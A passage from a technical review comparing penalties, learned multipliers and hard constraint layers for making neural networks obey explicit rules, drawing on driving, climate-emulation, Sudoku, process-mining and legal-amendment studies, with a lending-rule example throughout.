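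SAH-Drive scored 64 out of 100 on interPlan, a closed-loop benchmark of unusual situations. In the same paper's tests, its learned planner alone scored 62 and its rule-based planner alone scored 40, so switching between them added only two points to the better planner's score.

*Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) separates the rules that a path must satisfy from the choice among acceptable paths. At each step, two planners, PDM-Closed and the mostly learned FlowDrive\*, each propose a path. A verifier rejects any path that it predicts would lead to an at-fault collision within two seconds. The software then scores the remaining paths on safety, progress and comfort and takes the best. If the verifier rejects both, the car makes an emergency stop.

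Mosaic scored 54.1 on interPlan, compared with 44.1 for FlowDrive\* and 42.7 for PDM-Closed, each with the same verifier. The gain came mostly from dense traffic and from scenes with crashed cars, where each planner scored zero on its own. The table shows at-fault collisions across 1,118 nuPlan scenes, which are more ordinary than interPlan's.

| System | At-fault collisions |
|---|---|
| PDM-Closed with its original safety check | 25 |
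| FlowDrive\* with its original safety check | 25 |
| PDM-Closed with the new verifier | 17 |
| FlowDrive\* with the new verifier | 15 |
| Both planners with the new verifier (Mosaic) | 16 |
| Both planners without a verifier | 40 |

The verifier prevented the collisions, and choosing between planners improved the driving. The same structure makes sense for legal rules, because the verifier applies in every case and the weighting happens only among paths that pass it. However, Mosaic's verifier checks only for collisions. The simulated traffic may also favor rule-based planners. When *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaced the simulated traffic with more realistic drivers, rule-based and combined planners scored lower, while learned planners scored higher.

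The nuPlan tests also give the planners accurate positions for other vehicles. In *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, Look (2026) instead gave 16 rule-based planners the imperfect readings of UniAD, a network that drives from camera images. In a closed-loop simulator, nine of the 16 drove better than UniAD's learned planner, and the best scored 41.8, compared with 32.0 for UniAD's. The best rule-based planner also finished the route in 31 of the 182 runs in which UniAD's planner hit a car, but it was no better than UniAD's planner against cars that steered toward it. A rule-based planner can therefore be a useful fallback even when perception is poor.

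None of these driving scores shows whether a car obeys traffic law in general. *TrafficSignBench* (Smirnova, Zinkovich and colleagues, 2026) tested rules for 34 traffic signs in closed loop and counted a success only if the car obeyed the sign and reached its destination. Standard planners, which had no explicit access to the rules, succeeded in 2.9% to 9.0% of cases. Among them, CaRL had the highest ordinary driving score and the lowest success rate.

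Smirnova and colleagues then built versions of these planners that enforced the relevant rule wherever a sign applied. These versions obeyed the sign in 94% to 98% of cases and succeeded in 64% to 80%. Most of the remaining failures were due to crashes or missed destinations. After further training on successful drives by the rule-enforcing versions, a learned planner called PlanT-2 raised its success rate from 5.9% to 72.3%. It obeyed the sign in 96.6% of cases without a separate rule-based planner while driving. In a smaller test, hiding which sign was present cut its compliance from 90.3% to 28.9%, so it had learned to respond to the signs. Every planner received sign information directly from the simulator, so the results do not include errors in reading signs from camera images.

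## Whether compliance survives a change in the data

A lender that trains a model on this year's branch customers will use it on later applicants. More of those applicants may be unverified, or they may bring a kind of identity document that the model has never processed. Income may predict repayment less well than it used to, or the legislature may change identity law. These changes affect a model differently, so a claim that it complies "under distribution shift" is useful only if it specifies the change.

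### More cases where the rule applies

Suppose a model trained with a rule penalty approves 10% of unverified applicants. If unverified applicants rise from 5% to 30% of all applicants but are otherwise much like the earlier ones, the violation rate among them will stay at 10%, but the lender will commit 30 breaches per 1,000 applicants instead of 5. If training used a learned multiplier to cap the average rule loss over unverified applicants, the model will still meet that cap. It could easily exceed a cap on the average over *all* applicants, because that average rises sixfold.

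The mix of unverified applicants can also change. The earlier model approved 14% of these applicants, all of whom were customers of one broker. If that broker brings in half of the unverified applicants on the website, the violation rate rises to 50%.

To see how bad this can get, let v(x) be 1 if the model breaks the rule for applicants of type x and 0 if it doesn't. Let p(x) and q(x) be that type's share of unverified applicants in training and in use. If no type becomes more than k times as common, then

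violation rate in use = Σ q(x)v(x) ≤ k × Σ p(x)v(x) = k × violation rate in training.

The broker's customers became 50/14 = 3.6 times as common, and the violation rate rose by the same factor. The bound is the same for a fixed penalty and a learned multiplier, because both act only during training and leave an ordinary network. A layer that takes verification from the bank's records has a violation rate of zero for every type of customer, so no change in the mix can raise it. A change in the mix can still break limits on approval rates for whole groups, as the earlier example of city and rural customers showed.

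### New kinds of input

If a type of applicant never appeared in training, p(x) is zero and no finite k exists, so the bound gives no guarantee. The penalty or multiplier acted only on training cases, so the network's treatment of a new type of applicant depends on how it happens to extrapolate.

When the data changes, a hard constraint's guarantee remains as strong as before if the bank's records determine who is verified, but it may become much weaker if a network checks passports. Suppose the network accepted 2% of forged passports of the old design but accepts 20% of forgeries of a new one. A lender that approves every creditworthy applicant whose passport passes will then approve forgers ten times as often, while its software still counts no violations. Reasoning shortcuts add to this risk because, as Takemura and colleagues note, they fail on tasks outside the training distribution.

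The guarantee also requires exact calculation. Konathala and colleagues point out that several faster systems lose the guarantee because they approximate, for example by considering only the few most probable proofs of a conclusion.

Few experiments have measured how often a network trained with an explicit soft rule breaks that rule on unfamiliar inputs. The closest example comes from climate modeling. In *Achieving Conservation of Energy in Neural Network Emulators for Climate Modeling*, Beucler, Rasp and colleagues (2019) trained networks to predict how clouds affect the atmosphere. The networks predict 218 numbers from 304 inputs, and the inputs and outputs together must satisfy four conservation laws, for heat energy, mass, solar radiation and terrestrial radiation.

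Some versions had a penalty for violating the laws. Another predicted only 214 of the numbers and calculated the remaining four from the laws, so it could not break them. All the networks trained on three months of simulated weather on an ocean-covered planet. The researchers then tested them in the same climate and in one 4 °C warmer, where tropical temperatures were outside the training range. The table shows average squared errors and average squared violations, in the same units.

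| Network | Error, same climate | Violation, same climate | Error, warmer climate | Violation, warmer climate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 156 | 458 | 633 | 300,000 |
| Penalty, λ ≈ 0.01 | 154 | 125 | 471 | 2,000 |
| Penalty, λ = 1 | 177 | 5 | 496 | 470 |
| Laws built in | 169 | about 10⁻⁹ | 567 | about 10⁻⁹ |

With the penalty at λ = 1, the violation in the warmer climate was about 600 times smaller than without a constraint. But it was still 94 times larger than in the familiar climate, so testing the network only there would have greatly underestimated it. Its standard deviation was about four times its mean, which suggests that a small share of cases accounted for much of the violation.

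With the laws built in, violations stayed at the level of rounding error in both climates. All the networks became less accurate in the warmer climate, where errors roughly tripled or worse, and the network with built-in laws was less accurate there than either network with a penalty. A follow-up by Beucler, Pritchard and colleagues (2019), *Enforcing Analytic Constraints in Neural-Networks Emulating Physical Systems*, extended the method to nonlinear laws and found that building them in did not reduce performance.

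These experiments test hard constraints under ideal conditions, because the network receives the relevant facts as exact numbers and the training data obey the laws of physics. The lender can also have exact facts if it relies on its own records, but its past decisions will still contradict the rule.

Compliance can drop even without a deliberate change in the data. In *Controlling Neural Networks with Rule Representations*, Seo, Arık and colleagues (2021) trained networks to predict the motion of a double pendulum with friction, whose energy can only fall. They chose a penalty weight with which over 90% of predictions obeyed this rule on the validation set, but only 71.6% did on the test set. They also tried learned multipliers and chose the version that complied most often on the validation set, but only about 50% of its test predictions obeyed the rule.

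Their own method, DeepCTRL, uses separate parts of the network for the rule and the data, and lets the user adjust the strength of the rule after training. With the same 90% target, it reached 80.2% on the test set. Adjusting the strength could help when the data change. If the lender knows who is verified, it can count violations among new applicants without labels and strengthen the rule until the rate is acceptable, although there may be no setting that achieves this.

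### Sudoku with fewer clues

Kong, Zhang and Liu (2026) argue in *Position: Certified Correctness in Neural Constraint Reasoning Requires Symbolic Integration* that a symbolic program should check a network's outputs whenever the rules are explicit, easy to check and harmful to break. Much of their evidence comes from Sudoku. The training boards have 31 to 42 given digits and the harder test boards have 17 to 34, but the rules stay the same.

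The figures for neural networks come from *Artificial Kuramoto Oscillatory Neurons* (Miyato, Löwe and colleagues, 2024), which introduced AKOrN, a network whose units synchronize like coupled oscillators. The table shows the percentage of boards each network solved completely.

| Network | Boards like those in training | Boards with fewer clues |
|---|---|---|
| SATNet | 98.3 | 3.2 |
| Transformer | 98.6 | 5.2 |
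| Recurrent relational network | 99.8 | 28.6 |
| IRED | 99.4 | 62.1 |
| AKOrN | 100 | 89.5 |

AKOrN's result on the harder boards took a lot of computation. Running it for more steps raised its score from 17% to 52%, and choosing the best of 4,096 attempts at each board raised it to 89.5%.

Kong and colleagues contrast these results with the 100% achieved by NeurASP, in which a network reads the digits and a solver fills in the rest. But that figure comes from a different test, in which Yang, Ishay and Lee (2023, *NeurASP*) used their own images of Sudoku boards. The solver always found the solution when the network had read the digits correctly, so the share of boards solved matched the share read without error, which was 71% after training on 15 images and 100% after training on 25. Fewer clues would probably not have lowered the system's accuracy, because the solver can handle any valid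 board, but an unfamiliar font might have.

None of the networks in the table was given the rules of Sudoku. *SATNet* (2019) presents learning them from solved boards as its main achievement, and AKOrN also learned from solved boards. Their results give a lender reason to doubt that a network will learn identity law from lawful decisions alone. They do not show what happens to a network trained with a penalty for breaking an explicit rule. Kong and colleagues nevertheless use SATNet's collapse as evidence against soft constraints in general.

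Kong and colleagues' practical advice does not depend on that comparison. They propose checking every output and passing it to a solver if it fails. With AKOrN, 10.5% of the harder boards would go to the solver. For the lender, the check is a lookup in its records before each approval. The researchers acknowledge that legal rules are messier than Sudoku and may be only partly specified, but argue that checking the specified part is better than checking nothing. That argument is convincing for the loan rule, but less so for vague terms such as "immediate hazard".

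### A changed link between facts and outcomes

In a recession, applicants with the same files as before may default more often. The trained network still makes the same decision on the same file, so its accuracy falls but its compliance does not. This holds whether the rule was imposed by a penalty, a multiplier or a hard layer, provided that the model responds to verification itself. Suppose nearly all the unverified applicants in the training data came through one broker. A penalty or multiplier could then teach the network to refuse that broker's customers, and it would approve unverified applicants who came by another route. A hard layer that checks verification in the bank's records avoids this.

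Compliance can also change when the lender retrains the model on newer decisions. With λ = 0.7, the network gives unverified applicants an approval probability of 0.8/1.7 = 0.47, so the lender refuses them. If staff start approving 95% of these applicants instead of 80%, retraining raises the probability to 0.95/1.7 = 0.56, and the lender approves them all. A learned multiplier keeps the probability at 0.1 by rising from 7 to 8.5, while a hard constraint needs no adjustment.

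Seo and colleagues used 70,000 patient records to test DeepCTRL when the link between blood pressure and heart disease changes. Their rule was that a rise in blood pressure should raise the predicted risk of heart disease. They trained the model on a group with many exceptions to the usual pattern, then applied it to groups with fewer. Strengthening the rule after training lowered the prediction error, most clearly in the group with the fewest exceptions, but they did not measure how often the model broke the rule. The lower error is also unsurprising, because they had grouped the patients by whether their diagnosis fitted their blood pressure.

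Two studies of business processes from March 2026 use the hospital, loan and traffic-fine logs described earlier and add test cases whose recorded outcomes agree with the rules. In *Compliance-Aware Predictive Process Monitoring*, De Santis, Park and colleagues (2026) trained Logic Tensor Networks (LTNs) with six rules per log. The table shows F1 scores for transformers, averaged over five runs.

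| Model | Sepsis | Loans 2012 | Loans 2017 | Traffic fines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 73.7 | 56.2 | 68.9 | 78.2 |
| Rules as extra input features | 67.0 | 58.8 | 65.8 | 74.9 |
| Semantic loss | 67.7 | 61.0 | 68.3 | 78.8 |
| LTN, labels only | 74.5 | 57.5 | 74.2 | 76.9 |
| LTN with rules | 92.1 | 61.4 | 75.4 | 80.2 |

The LTN with rules scored highest on every log, and by a wide margin on sepsis. On the 2017 loans, however, the rules added only about one point. The LTN trained on labels alone already had most of the advantage over the plain transformer.

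Semantic loss raised the score on the 2012 loans, lowered it on sepsis and changed little elsewhere. De Santis and colleagues attribute this to semantic loss acting only as a regularizer, an extra term that slightly influences training. This can't be the whole explanation, because an LTN's rules are also terms in its loss. The weak effect is consistent with *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors*, where semantic loss with correct formulas raised F1 by at most 0.02 on average.

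### How the enriched test favors models with rules

The enriched part of the test set includes only cases whose recorded outcomes match what the applicable rules require. For example, one rule is that late antibiotics in older surgical patients lead to complications. Every selected patient to whom it applies had complications, so a model that applied only this rule would be right about all of them.

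Suppose a network without rules is right 75% of the time, whether or not a case agrees with the rules. A second network has the rules and is right in every case that agrees with them, but is only as accurate as the first in other cases. If 4% of the test cases agree with the rules, the second network's accuracy is one percentage point higher. If 32% do, it is eight points higher, although neither network has changed.

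Those percentages are close to the real ones. In the two-stage study, De Santis and colleagues report that 4% of the sepsis training cases complied with the rules, compared with 32.3% of the enriched test set. The table shows how many F1 points the two-stage LTN gained over the same network without logic, both on the enriched set and on the study's ordinary test on later cases, described earlier.

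| Log | LSTM, later cases | LSTM, enriched test | Transformer, later cases | Transformer, enriched test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 5.2 | 16.7 | 1.8 | 12.7 |
| Loans 2012 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.3 | 8.6 |
| Loans 2017 | 1.2 | 9.3 | 1.4 | 6.9 |
| Traffic fines | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.6 |

On sepsis and the 2017 loans, most of the gain appears only on the enriched test. The selection of cases may not fully explain this difference, because the training also differed slightly between the two settings. On the 2012 loans, the gain was similar on both tests, which is better evidence that the rules helped.

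Whether the selection is fair depends on the rule. For a legal rule, it makes sense to score a model only on lawful decisions, as Goyal and colleagues did. But the outcome in the sepsis log is whether the patient went into intensive care. A patient who received antibiotics late and recovered anyway has not broken any rule, and a test set with few such patients reveals few of the rule's mistakes. The rules in both the compliance study and the two-stage study come from experts or from the logs, not from statutes.

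The compliance study measures compliance separately, as the share of applicable rules that the model's prediction satisfied. The LTN with rules did best where few training cases complied, as in the sepsis log. On the 2017 loans, where 44% of the training cases complied, networks without rules were competitive. This suggests that a network can learn a rule from a soft constraint even when few of its training cases follow the rule, which is encouraging for the lender.

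De Santis and colleagues excluded methods that impose the rules after prediction, calling them an oracle that does not shape what the network learns. The missing comparison matters a lot for law. A lender, for example, would want to know whether training with the rule is any better than using an ordinary network followed by a simple check. If the rules don't conflict and the facts are known, such a check would satisfy every applicable rule and be right in every selected case to which a rule applies.

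In the two-stage study, adding all the rules without weighting or pruning also lowered F1 on the enriched sepsis test, to 37.5 with an LSTM and 30.4 with a transformer. The compliance study used neither weighting nor pruning and still scored above 90 with both architectures, so the results probably depend heavily on which rules go into training.

### When the law changes after training

Laws are amended often enough to affect any model trained on old decisions. Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot (2026), in *NitiBench+*, checked 156,650 decisions of four Thai courts and found that 50.7% cite law that has since been amended or repealed. The share was 67.1% for the Supreme Court, whose decisions go back to 1935, and 23.3% for an appeal court whose decisions begin in 2016.

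In a 2014 case, a woman had died without a spouse, children, parents or a named beneficiary, and her sister claimed a lump sum from the social security fund. The court refused because the law did not list siblings among the heirs. A 2015 amendment added them. A network trained on the 2014 decision would learn to refuse a claim that the current law allows.

A penalty or a multiplier cannot guarantee compliance after the legal rule changes, because the finished network has learned the old rule. The engineer has to retrain it with a new formula, and the old records will contain decisions that were lawful at the time but contradict the new rule. Retraining with a multiplier at least sets the new weight automatically.

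When an engineer edits the formula for a hard constraint, the output immediately satisfies the new version, but accuracy may still suffer. Suppose a car's output layer returns 33 meters plus a positive number from the network, and a new law raises the minimum distance to 36 meters. Changing the constant to 36 makes every output lawful, but it also adds three meters to distances that were already long enough.

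A new rule may also depend on facts that the system doesn't yet have. In one Sudoku variant tested in NeurASP, no digit may repeat a chess knight's move away, and in another, no digit may repeat on a main diagonal. Yang and colleagues handle both by adding rules to the solver and keeping the same trained digit reader. A third variant uses colored boards, so they had to train a new reader, which required 70 images. Similarly, an engineer can add an exception for ambulances in one line if the system already records that the vehicle is on an emergency call, but otherwise has to find a source for that fact.

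Tests of legal AI after a change in the law are recent and mostly concern models without explicit rules. In *LawShift*, Han, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested how five models that predict court judgments respond to 31 types of statutory revision, such as a narrower offense, an extra condition or a different sentence. The revisions were invented, so no court had decided cases under them. The researchers instead worked out how each revision should affect the result and compared the models' predictions before and after it.

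The models did poorly when the prediction should change. They were reliable when it should stay the same, but a model that ignored the statute completely would also pass those tests. Han and colleagues also found that all the models handled explicit changes better than changes expressed indirectly, which suggests that the models relied partly on keywords.

*WuYu-EnvLE-Bench* (2026) uses a similar design for environmental law. It presents the same facts twice, once with the original provision and once with an altered version written by a language model. Only some of the alterations should change the penalty.

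In the Thai study, Akarajaradwong and colleagues gave 13 language models either the version of the law in force when the court decided or the current version. When a provision had been amended, using the current version lowered the average score by 0.25 on a ten-point scale. The average fell by 0.45 where the amendment changed the rule itself, and did not fall where it changed only the wording. They also examined 53 legal benchmarks from 19 jurisdictions and found none that grades a model on using the right version of the law.

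Models can fail to apply an amendment long after it takes effect. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) tested three chatbots, including GPT-5.2, on Indian contract law. The chatbots scored 80% to 100% on sets of cases about settled principles such as offer and acceptance, but only 50% to 70% on cases involving a 2018 amendment and related developments. That last set had only ten cases, so each one changes a score by ten percentage points, and stronger models are now available.

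All of these models either received the statute as text or learned it in training. No published study seems to have tested whether a network that learned an explicit statutory rule through a penalty can then follow an amended version.

### A test that would settle the matter

A decisive experiment would need a real statute, past decisions that include some breaches, and facts that people had established without relying on the model. It would compare five versions of the same network:

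- one trained without the rule
- one with a fixed penalty
- one with a learned multiplier
- one trained with a hard layer that holds the facts fixed
- the version without the rule, followed by a simple check

The researchers would then change one thing at a time. They could raise the share of unverified applicants from 5% to 30%, introduce a new identity document, or take cases from branches with different approval habits, and test the model with and without retraining. To test changes in the law, they would need at least one amendment that tightens the rule, one that loosens it and one that changes only the wording. They should choose test cases by their facts, never by whether the recorded decision agrees with the rule.

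Buleshnyi and colleagues' task generator could provide an easy first round of tests, because it lets researchers set the rules and the difficulty of the data separately. They would have to add rule violations to the training labels, since by default the generator makes every sample satisfy the rules.

For each version, the paper should report the violation rate based on the true facts and the rate based on the model's own readings of them. A large difference would show that the model obeys the formula but misreads the facts. The paper should also report how often the model approves creditworthy, verified applicants, since a model could avoid violations by refusing everyone. Finding no breaches among about 300 unverified applicants would show, with 95% confidence, that the true violation rate is below 1%.

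The climate results suggest that the networks trained with a penalty or a multiplier are unlikely to keep breaches below 1% on new documents as well as familiar ones. If they did, a hard layer would add little. The result is harder to predict when the model has to read the documents itself. All five versions could then misread a forged passport of a new design, and the version with the hard layer might produce as many real breaches as the one trained with a penalty.
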